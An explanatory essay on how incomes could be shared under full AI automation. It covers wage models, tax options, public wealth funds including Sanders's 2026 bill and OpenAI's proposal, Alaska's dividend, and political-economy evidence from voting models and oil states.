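In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that wages could survive full automation. He assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work, including physical work through machines they control, and that computing capacity keeps growing. He calls work such as producing energy or food a bottleneck, because the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. In his model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. Firms may leave other work, such as hospitality, entirely to people.

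Human work then earns the value of the computing it saves. If doing an accountant's job for a year takes computing capacity that could otherwise produce $60,000 worth of goods, the accountant earns $60,000. Labour keeps a positive wage in Restrepo's model, as in the bottom row of the table above, although Albrecht writes that it would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. The wage stops growing with the economy. Jobs that firms never automate cannot pay more than the value of the computing they save, because a higher wage would make them worth automating.

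As computing capacity grows, labour's share of income goes to zero, though possibly not soon. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together performed about 10^21 a second in 2023, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, then by his formula labour's share stays above 1 percent until capacity reaches 8 million to 800 million times its 2023 level. If AI can do a person's job with much less computing, labour's share falls sooner and the wage is lower.

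Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so they would work outside it only if they earned at least as much there.

The proof covers only the total across workers, so some can lose while others gain. Workers with a rare skill, for example, lose their wage premium when a computer can do their job. The proof also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in a zone without AI would also need farmland and energy, and would have to outbid data centres and robot factories for them. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both, which is more plausible for energy than for land.

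In other models, people could lose out while the economy grows. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption by about 18 percent in one scenario, and total wages also rise, yet low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would without automation. They depend on wages that automation threatens and own too little capital to share in the gains. Edhan and Hellman find that total labour income can shrink as jobs disappear, even while average pay in the remaining jobs rises. Average wage statistics would miss this loss because they leave out people who no longer earn a wage.

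The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds the premises absurd. He sees no reason to assume that people would still own the capital, or that the law would still protect their property, once AI systems were far more capable than their owners. If he is right, today's shareholders are less secure than Trammell and Patel suppose, but people who own nothing would be no better off.

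Mowshowitz also questions whether inequality would matter in such a rich world. If he and his family had a thousand times what they have now and never aged, he would not mind other people owning galaxies, though he shares the worry that great wealth turns into political power. Patel considers such gaps in wealth hard to justify even if everyone lives well.

They agree more about absolute poverty. Mowshowitz argues that people with neither capital nor pay would starve without transfers, even if goods were cheap. He adds that a very small tax could support everyone in comfort if a government were still able to collect it. In the savings example, the family that fell behind still ended up with $11.7 million, but it started with $100,000, and a quarter of Americans have no wealth to invest.

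## Should people be paid from taxes or own part of the capital?

A government that wants everyone to live on what machines produce can tax the machines' owners and hand out the money, or it can give everyone a share of the machines. At first, people may receive the same amount either way.

If two people have capital incomes of 10 and 90, a 40 percent tax collects 4 from the first and 36 from the second. If the government splits the 40 equally, they end up with 26 and 74. If it instead leaves incomes untaxed, pools 40 percent of each person's shares and gives each of them half the pool, their incomes are again 26 and 74.

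A few years later a new parliament cuts the tax to 20 percent. The poorer person now gets 18 and the richer one 82. Under the share scheme they would still get 26 and 74, because the poorer person owns 26 percent of the capital. Parliament could take the shares back or tax the dividends, but confiscating something people own is usually harder than cutting a tax rate.

A weakness of shares is that the pool can grow more slowly than private capital. Suppose people spend all the dividends from the pooled 40 percent, while private owners reinvest enough for the rest to grow by 10 percent a year. After twenty years the pool's share of all capital would fall from 40 percent to about 9 percent, whereas a 40 percent tax would still collect 40 percent of capital income. Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone an ownership stake in productive assets, partly because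 they expect the stakes to grow automatically with the capital stock. The stakes will do so only if they also cover new companies and newly issued shares.

### Which taxes could pay for it?

Governments in rich countries rely heavily on taxing pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out the most that such a tax could raise as a share of output:

maximum share = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

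Here α is the capital share and ε measures how much people cut their hours as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the tax can raise at most 50 percent of output when capital owners receive a third of income, but less than 10 percent when they receive nine tenths. The revenue might not fall in dollars, since output would be much larger. But a basic income that kept pace with the economy would need another source of funding.

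Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return on capital, the least an investor will accept for building something, from rent, which is anything above that. Taxing the normal return discourages building, while taxing rent does not. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a high profit may be just the reward for a risk that paid off.

| What the government taxes | Who can escape | Effect on growth |
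|---|---|---|
| Capital, including computers and robots | Owners who move assets or profits abroad | Slows it by lowering the reward for investing |
| Consumption | People who buy off the books, and owners who never spend | Small if the rate stays constant |
| Land | Almost nobody | None if the tax leaves out buildings |
| Energy | Data centres that move abroad | Makes machines dearer to run, but may cut pollution |
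| AI use (token tax) | Firms that charge less for software and more for hardware | Small if only final consumers pay |
| Permits to build robots or computing hardware | Builders outside the countries that take part | Slows it by design once the cap binds |

A tax on returns penalises people for waiting to spend. Someone who invests $100 at 10 percent a year has $673 after twenty years. If the government takes 40 percent of the return each year, they have only $321. Someone who spends the $100 today pays none of this tax. The tax could greatly slow growth under full automation, because growth would come mainly from reinvesting in machines. Suppose machines return 20 percent a year and people discount the future by 4 percent. In the simplest version of Korinek and Lockwood's savings rule, a 40 percent tax on returns then cuts growth from about 15 percent a year to 7.5 percent. After ten years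 the economy is half the size it would have been. Real savers may respond less, but the calculation shows why Korinek and Lockwood look for another tax first.

They prefer a tax on consumption as long as people do most of the consuming. A constant rate takes the same proportion whether people spend now or later, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. It also reaches old fortunes when their owners spend them. If the two people with 10 and 90 spend everything, a 67 percent tax on purchases, shared equally, leaves them with goods worth 26 and 74, as the 40 percent income tax did.

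Consumption tax rates would have to be high. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all current American taxes with a consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5 percent. By the same arithmetic, adding a basic income worth 15 percent of average income would raise the rate to 60 percent. People would then have strong reasons to pay in cash or to do things themselves instead of buying them. Where this limits the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return to capital, despite the harm to saving. Growiec and colleagues add that consumption taxes usually fall more heavily on the poor, who spend most of what they have, though equal payments to everyone can more than make up for this.

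A consumption tax collects little from owners who spend little. If the richer of the two people spends only 10 of the 90 and reinvests the rest, the government can't collect most of the tax until the heirs spend the money, if they ever do. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case, an economy in which a few owners already have all they want, or AI systems control the capital and keep reinvesting. In that economy they would tax capital directly, taking part of it each year while the rest keeps growing.

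In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent of the capital stock a year. With a 20 percent return, that takes roughly a quarter of each year's gain. If people are less willing to put off consumption, the best rate rises to about 11 percent, or more than 60 percent of the gain. Korinek sits unpaid on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

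The case for taxing land is that owners cannot move it to a tax haven and the tax does not reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Lockwood extend this case to radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets. They warn that the supply of some resources only looks fixed. A heavy tax on known deposits of rare earths, for example, would discourage companies from prospecting for more. Growiec and colleagues find energy attractive to tax because utilities already meter it. But natural resources still earn only a small share of income, so for now these taxes could not pay for much.

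Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which governments would cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build up to the cap, and share the proceeds among citizens. Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax combined with a basic income, but harder to evade because builders pay before the machines exist. The comparison understates the effect of the cap, because a tax lets investors build as much as they like if they pay, while a cap limits the total. With the number of permits fixed, their price and the citizens' payments could swing widely with demand for machines.

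Taxes aimed only at robots or AI are difficult to apply because the machines' contribution is hard to measure. Suppose a worker alone moves 10 boxes an hour, a robot alone moves 20, and together they move 60. Removing the robot reduces output by 50 boxes and removing the worker reduces it by 40, so counting contributions this way gives a total of 90 boxes when only 60 were moved. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ledger to divide the credit. One of its methods, the Shapley value, averages what each party adds when it joins first and when it joins second. This credits the robot with 35 boxes and the worker with 25. The paper proposes taxing the company that benefits, since a robot cannot owe tax. The ledger would need detailed records of each task, and the companies that keep those records would have reason to understate the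 robots' part. Under full automation there would be no worker's contribution to separate out, but a tax on AI alone would still have to separate the software's contribution from the hardware's.

### Why a token tax could fade

A token tax would charge for AI use, either by the token or as a percentage of the price. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, that an AI model reads or writes. Growiec and colleagues expect the tax to become useless in the long run.

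In this model, software and hardware are gross complements, because more copies of a program are useless without more chips to run them on. Once AI can do all essential work, software can be copied onto whatever hardware exists, but every extra chip still has to be manufactured. The supply of hardware therefore limits growth, so hardware owners collect the income.

With one convenient choice of numbers, their production function gives

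software's share of income = K / (K + S)

where K is the amount of hardware and S the amount of software. If the two are equal, software earns half of all income, and a 20 percent tax on it raises 10 percent of total income. If there is nine times as much software as hardware, software's share drops to 10 percent and the tax raises 2 percent. At 99 times as much, the tax raises 0.2 percent.

This prediction depends on competition. A company with a much better model than anyone else could keep charging for it, however cheaply it could make copies. The prediction also assumes that software income is taxed separately from hardware income. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax what consumers pay for AI services, exempting business use. That price includes the cost of renting chips, so the tax could still raise money even if the software were nearly free.

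### Does a basic income by itself reduce inequality?

Growiec and colleagues write that a basic income alone is neutral for inequality, because giving everyone the same amount does not change the variance of incomes, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If the people with 10 and 90 each receive 50 from outside the economy, they have 60 and 140. Each is still 40 away from the mean, so the variance stays at 1,600.

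The paper, however, measures income relative to the mean, and the payment doubles the mean from 50 to 100. Each person's income was 80 percent away from the mean and is now 40 percent away, so the variance of relative income falls from 0.64 to 0.16. The Gini coefficient halves, from 0.4 to 0.2, although Growiec and colleagues expect it to change only slightly. Their claim holds for absolute gaps between people, but not for the relative measure they chose.

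Their practical advice holds despite the mistake. The money for a basic income rarely comes from outside, so the effect depends on who pays. If the government collects 10 from each person and pays 10 to each, nothing changes on any measure. If it instead collects 40 percent of each income to fund equal payments, the gap between the two people shrinks from 80 to 48.

### How much control comes with the money?

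Trammell and Ho rank proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. A basic income gives very little, since people can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A public wealth fund, a pool of assets owned by the state, gives more control because the state can also vote as a shareholder. The fund also keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, where the state might not be able to tax it. With universal basic capital, people receive the dividends and cast the shareholder votes themselves. In the most extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine owners with devices that could switch off machines.

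They acknowledge that control has more than one dimension. If 100 million people each own a tiny share of a company, most will never read its annual report, and its managers can safely ignore them. A public fund that votes its shares might give the same people more influence, if its managers answer to the public.

People could save part of a basic income and buy shares with it, so the state needs a reason to give them capital instead of cash. One possible reason is that people who grew up expecting to live on wages may save too little. Trammell and Ho also suggest that wide ownership protects everyone, including people who own nothing, because if a few people controlled the machines, they could gain control of politics too. A large investor can also do some things more cheaply than millions of small ones, or buy into private companies that small savers cannot. The lower costs are a reason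 to set up a public fund, while the worry about saving is a reason to give people personal shares that they cannot freely sell.

### Why personal shares may have to be unsellable

Suppose everyone receives a stake that pays $1,000 a year and would sell for $20,000. A woman with a large medical bill sells hers to a richer neighbour. The sale itself doesn't make her poorer, but after she pays the bill, she has no stake and her neighbour has two. Her children may have none either. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate stakes, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. A ban on sales would also have to cover loans secured on the stake.

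The ban has two drawbacks. The woman might have been right to sell, and people who can't sell must keep their shares even when the company is doing badly. A government could lessen the second problem by letting people swap one company's shares for another's, but not for cash.

The American economist John Roemer designed an economy along these lines in 1994, a precedent that Growiec and colleagues mention. Every adult would receive an equal number of coupons, which they could use only to buy shares in mutual funds. The funds would use the coupons to buy shares in companies. People could switch between funds and would receive dividends in ordinary money, but nobody could buy coupons or shares with money, so the rich could not buy out the poor. When people died, their shares would return to the state, which would give coupons to the next generation. Share prices, in coupons, would still rise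 and fall with a company's prospects, so managers would face some of the discipline of a stock market.

Under Roemer's plan, older shareholders could gain from running companies down. An 85-year-old who can't sell his shares or leave them to his children does best with a company that pays out everything now, even if it stops replacing its machines. The plan would need rules to prevent this. Today's stock markets have less need of such rules, because a shareholder who plans to sell next year cares what the company will be worth then.

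### Sanders's bill and OpenAI's fund

American politicians and AI companies proposed several public ownership stakes in 2026. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware, large AI models or advanced robots. Each would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would be left with 5 percent.

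The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's market value each year on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing. If all of that money went to direct payments, about 340 million Americans would each receive roughly $1,030 a year.

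Finding that money could be difficult. Under the bill, payments could never require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends. Fast-growing companies usually reinvest their profits instead of paying them out. If dividends came to 1 percent of the shares' value, they would cover only about $200 a person. The fund could use its votes to push for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

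Sanders's office describes the transfer as a one-time tax, but the bill would also require a company that later issues shares to give the fund an equal number of new ones. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $210 billion, of which the fund owns $105 billion, the new investors own $10 billion, and the existing private owners own $95 billion, down from $100 billion. Because the existing owners lose $5 billion when the company raises $10 billion, they would much rather it borrowed or grew more slowly. The matching rule does prevent the public's stake from shrinking, as it did in the twenty-year example, but it also acts as a heavy continuing tax on new investment. The Center Square, a news service, reported that some analysts also expected the bill to drive AI companies abroad.

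In April, OpenAI proposed a smaller, voluntary version. Companies would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", which could pay citizens directly whether or not they had savings, according to Fortune (2026). By July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...* (Moon, 2026).

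At OpenAI's valuation of about $850 billion, 5 percent of the company would be worth $43 billion, or $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 percent a year, each person would get about $6. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 percent, the yearly payment would be about $100. The donations would not discourage investment much, but the payments would be too small to replace anyone's wages.

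Talks between officials and several AI companies were at an early stage in June, and Anthropic was not taking part, according to 董's *美国政府拟收购AI公司股份并向全民派息*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the American news site NOTUS. Fortune noted that the administration would probably need Congress's approval to hold the shares.

Neither plan had led to a fund by October. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Information's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reported that some of the largest public pension plans were likely to profit from AI shares long before any national fund existed, which may benefit some Americans.

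### What the poll asked

In July several news outlets reported that 69 percent of Americans supported making AI companies hand over half their stock. The figure comes from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults conducted between 18 and 29 June. The polling company published the survey as its own and named no outside sponsor. Support was 82 percent among Democrats, 77 percent among independents and 59 percent among Republicans.

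Verasight randomly gave some respondents a version that named Sanders. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* printed the wording. These respondents read that Sanders had recently proposed legislation that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", then said whether they supported or opposed it. Support was 64 percent overall and 48 percent among Republicans. If half the sample saw each version, the margin of error on each overall figure is about 4 points, so chance alone could explain the drop from 69 to 64 percent.

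The poll question described a benefit but did not mention that existing shareholders would lose half their stake or that companies might invest less. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, raised property rights and lost investment as objections, along with the effect of the wording. The poll is good evidence that the idea appeals to people when they first hear it, but weaker evidence that support would last through a campaign in which opponents described the drawbacks.

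### A fund that owns one industry

Public wealth funds run by national or state governments are usually called sovereign wealth funds. They normally invest a government's surplus revenue (Schena 2026). A government with oil money can spread it over many companies and industries. Sanders's fund would instead receive its shares directly from AI and robotics companies and would own little else. The blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that these companies are very different from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds that Sanders cites as models.

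Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. If the shares halved in value, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and the yearly payment would fall from $1,030 to about $515, which would hurt anyone who relied on it for rent.

Korinek and Lockwood see an advantage in the same risk, because AI shares would work as insurance against automation. The shares should pay more if AI replaces most workers and wages fall. If AI disappoints, they earn little, but most people still have their wages. The shares would be most useful as insurance if people got them early, before anyone knew how far automation would go.

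The insurance pays out only if the profits go to companies in the fund. Even if automation succeeds, competition between AI companies might keep their profits low. The gains would then go to firms that use AI, to consumers through lower prices, or to landowners. A fund that owned shares in every industry would cover most of these cases, though it would gain less if a few AI companies took all the gains. A tax on all capital income would also cover most of them, and it would apply to companies not yet founded.

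### Regulator and shareholder

A government that owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest, because it also has to regulate the company. Suppose a safety agency is deciding whether to delay a new model, and the delay would reduce the developer's value by $20 billion. The public would lose $1 billion if it held a 5 percent stake and $10 billion if it held 50 percent, and the larger loss would slightly reduce everyone's yearly payment. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict even for the smaller stake.

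Some critics suspect that the conflict is part of the attraction for the companies. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government with so much at stake would have an incentive to keep the companies from failing. Sanders's bill would bar the fund from rescuing a failing company, but Congress could still do so with other money.

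Ownership might also make regulation stricter. Under the bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and place directors on company boards. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment as well as financial solvency, and its directors could pursue those goals even against the company's financial interests. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes in major companies, arguing that critics overlook their civic benefits. But a safety measure that cost a company $20 billion would cost private shareholders and the fund $10 billion each, and some of the people who depend on the fund might prefer a larger payment to the safety measure.

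The fund's owning half of every large AI company could also weaken competition. If one company cuts its prices to win customers from another, the fund loses on one holding what it gains on the other, and the lower prices reduce total profits. The bill would forbid the commission from coordinating rivals, but it would be difficult to detect a commission that weakened competition just by never urging companies to compete harder.

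Taxing companies makes the conflict milder, because a general tax gives the government no reason to protect one company from its competitors and gives officials no seats on the board. Some conflict remains, because a treasury that takes 40 percent of profits also loses money when regulation reduces them. A public fund could reduce the conflict almost as much by holding non-voting shares in a wide range of companies. It would still receive dividends from companies that moved abroad, but citizens would give up the additional control that Trammell and Ho count as an advantage of owning capital.

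## Who holds the power to decide the shares?

Whether the money comes from taxes or publicly owned shares, someone has to decide how much each person receives, and someone else may be able to change that decision later.

| Who decides | What they can settle | What they cannot bind |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature | Taxes, payments and who qualifies | The next legislature |
| Courts applying a constitution | Limits that outlast an election | A majority large enough to amend the constitution, or a government that defies the judges |
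| An independent public fund | Investments, and payouts within its rules | The legislature that wrote the rules |
| A company and its owners | Prices, dividends and donations | Later owners, unless a contract or charter ties them |
| A foundation | Grants for the purposes its founder chose | Money that belongs to anyone else |
| A citizens' assembly | Proposals from a randomly selected group of people | Parliament, unless a law gives the assembly's vote force |

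Full automation could make foundations much more important. American law requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher. A foundation that earned 20 percent and spent 5 would keep growing, and its trustees do not answer to voters. Companies can pledge to share a windfall, but outsiders can seldom sue if a company breaks its pledge.

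The essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes permanent citizens' assemblies, arguing that elections and parliaments will not adapt well enough to AI. Most assemblies so far have only given advice. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, but parliament still had to call the referendum that changed the constitution a year later.

How long a payment lasts depends largely on how many of these bodies must agree to cut it. Several of them have been involved in the dividend that Alaska has paid its residents since 1982.

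### Alaska's fund and its dividend

In 1976, as oil money began to arrive, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25 percent of mineral royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but may not spend it. The amendment does not mention a dividend and leaves the use of the fund's earnings to ordinary law. By 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion. Trammell and Ho contrast it with Norway's fund, which pays for public services instead of sending people money.

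Alaska's legislature first planned to pay residents $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood in 1959, so long-standing residents would have received more. The US Supreme Court struck down that plan in 1982, in *Zobel v. Williams*, and the state paid every eligible resident $1,000 instead.

Under the formula in state law, officials add up the fund's net income over five years, take 21 percent of the total, and divide half of that among the recipients:

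dividend = (0.5 × 0.21 × five years' net income) / number of recipients

If the fund earned $3 billion in each of the five years and 630,000 people qualified, each would receive $2,500. Using five years of income keeps one bad year from eliminating the payment.

Oil prices collapsed after 2014, and Alaska, which had abolished its income tax in 1980, ran a deficit of several billion dollars. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, in line with the formula, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed $666 million of it. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

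State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law transferred the money automatically and left the governor nothing to veto. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State*. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the court found that the 1976 amendment made no exception for dividends. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend every year, as it does funding for schools and roads, and the governor can reduce it.

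A 2018 law limits how much the state may draw from the fund each year, now 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years. The law does not settle how much of the draw goes to dividends, and politicians have argued about it ever since. The dividend formula is still law, but the state did not pay the full amount in any year from 2016 to 2025. Residents received $1,114 in 2021 and $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high and Alaskans were electing a governor. The payment then fell to $1,312 in 2023, rose to $1,702 in 2024 and dropped to $1,000 in 2025. The amounts for 2022 and 2024 include extra money for energy costs. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it bought more than three times as much as the 2025 payment.

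The principal survived because politicians could not spend it without asking voters to amend the constitution. The dividend, however, depended on an ordinary law and a yearly vote. A basic income set up like the dividend would be just as easy to cut.

Most voters receive the dividend, so it is puzzling that they put up with the cuts. A $1,000 cut takes as much from a cleaner as from an oil executive, whereas a flat income tax that raised the same total would take only $500 from someone with half the average income. Most people have below-average incomes, so most would have been better off with the tax. Yet the state senate rejected an income tax in 2017.

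### What a majority should want

The best-known economic model of voting on redistribution predicts that the majority would choose a redistributive tax. In Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981), people vote on a flat tax on earnings, and the government divides the revenue equally. Poorer voters prefer higher rates, so under majority rule the voter with the median income decides the rate. A few very high incomes pull the average above the median, so the median voter gains from some redistribution. That voter does not choose a 100 percent tax, because people work less when the government takes more.

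Suppose each percentage point of tax reduces everyone's earnings by 1 percent of what they would earn untaxed. If m is the median income divided by the average income, the model gives

median voter's preferred tax rate = (1 − m) / (2 − m)

The preferred rate is about 17 percent when the median is 80 percent of the average, and 33 percent when the median is half the average. A median voter who earned nothing would choose 50 percent, the rate that raises the most money.

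Under full automation most voters might have no earnings, and the model suggests they would vote for very large transfers. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to limit taxes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than pay. The main constraint on taxes would then be the risk that investors save less or move their money abroad.

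Meltzer and Richard's model leaves out those investors because its economy has no capital or saving. It also assumes that voters understand the effects of taxes and choose a single tax rate and payment, and that the government does what the majority wants. Real voters may have mixed interests. Meltzer and Richard noticed that some retired people favour more redistribution but low taxes on capital and property.

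The evidence for the model is mixed. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, found little support in data on American states from 1979 to 1991 for the prediction that redistribution grows as incomes become more unequal. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, note that other data often contradict it too. *On the Size of US Government* uses a version with saving and wealth, which predicts total transfers close to those in the postwar United States. But matching the level of transfers in one country is an easier test than predicting how transfers change with inequality.

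The assumption that matters most for full automation is that votes decide policy. If a wealthy minority could ignore an election, the median voter's preferences would matter little.

### Why elites gave people the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why the elites who ran nineteenth-century governments gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Britain extended the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the income Gini coefficient in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

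Acemoglu and Robinson, who shared the 2024 economics prize, argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution and had no other believable way to promise redistribution. A payment can calm a crowd today, but the elite has no reason to keep paying once the crowd has gone home. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) calls this a commitment problem in its background paper for the prize. Giving people the vote solves it by letting them set future taxes.

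A numerical version of their model shows when the elite has to give way. Suppose 80 percent of people are poor and have an income of 10 a year each, while the rest have 60, so the average is 20. The poor can always win a revolution, but it destroys half the economy, which leaves each of them with 12.5. The highest tax anyone can collect is 40 percent. In a democracy the poor majority chooses that rate, and each poor person ends up with 14.

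The elite would rather keep power and pay out the 40 percent only in years when the poor are organised enough to revolt. If such years come at random, one in five on average, and people discount the future by 5 percent a year, the offer is worth about 11 a year to the poor on average. They would gain more by revolting, so the elite has to give them the vote. If the poor could revolt in more than about 60 percent of years, they would be paid often enough to accept the offer, and the elite could keep the vote to itself. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which then had the most developed socialist party, created a welfare state without extending the franchise.

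Wage earners have something to lose in a revolution. In the model, a revolt that destroyed 70 percent of the economy would leave each poor person with 7.5, less than the 10 they already have. People with no wages or transfers would have nothing, so even 7.5 would tempt them to revolt. Automation therefore makes an elite safer only if it also helps the elite defeat a revolt, for example with robot police. If it did, the elite in the model would have no reason to share.

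In their model, however, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away again. They acknowledge that coups happen but argue that it is hard to exclude people once they have the vote and have formed parties. If that stayed true, a country that was already a democracy when automation arrived would keep redistributing. The pessimists therefore have to explain how voters would lose power they already have.

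Fear of revolution may also be only part of the explanation. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within elites and pressure from the middle class probably played a part, especially in votes for women. The essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* favours an explanation based on citizens' leverage, through strikes, taxes and military service, but concedes that there is no single accepted theory. If changing values were a major cause, the loss of work alone is less likely to end democracy.

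### How voters might lose their power

Trammell and Patel cite the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that once AI takes away ordinary people's economic power, they will lose their political power too. A government with robot soldiers, for example, could ignore people who refused to serve. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because voters who lived on transfers would have good reason to demand larger ones.

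The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies this reasoning to government budgets. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten the organisations' power. When a state taxes wages, building schools raises its revenue, because educated workers earn more. If its revenue comes from AI companies instead, it loses that reason to build them. Parents might still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that the state would have little incentive to pay for those teachers.

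Drago and Laine compare this future with countries that depend on oil revenue. In 2022 taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that if other governments came to rely on AI companies to a similar extent, it would be a sign that the "curse" they describe had taken hold. They also worry that a state that taxed AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind rivals that did not.

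*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and state institutions. Governments now need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and people in each of these roles can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their jobs, elections could continue, but citizens would have much less leverage over the government. A basic income would not restore that leverage, because people who live on state payments depend on the state more than it depends on them.

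People could lose influence over how resources are shared without anyone seizing power. Ministries and companies may each replace staff because AI does the work better or more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses of influence to reinforce one another, since people with economic power can shape the news and politics, which in turn affect who gains economically. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. But in the early stages people would still have votes and jobs, which they could use to change course if they saw the danger in time.

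### What happens in countries that live on oil

Oil states are the closest available test, because a government that sells oil can pay its bills without taxing its people. The results vary widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Autocrats have ruled both countries since the 1970s, and both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

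Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's welfare state partly by the threat of revolt, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

The broader evidence on democracy is discouraging. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found that petroleum is the only resource consistently linked to less democracy. It also found that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. One analysis it cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy.

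Oil countries differ from others in many ways besides oil, and these differences might explain the pattern. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), therefore looked at how individual countries changed as their resource income rose and fell from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to harm democracy. They judged that at most eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources were "cursed", and that the other 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

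Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that little can be learned about oil from most of those two centuries. No country produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, until 1918. Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 by 2006. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts.

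Andersen and Ross found that from 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. When they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the difference was fivefold. They also objected to the judgement about the 53 countries, because Haber and Menaldo had not compared them with countries without resources. The oil states had become slightly more democratic over time, but the others had made much more progress.

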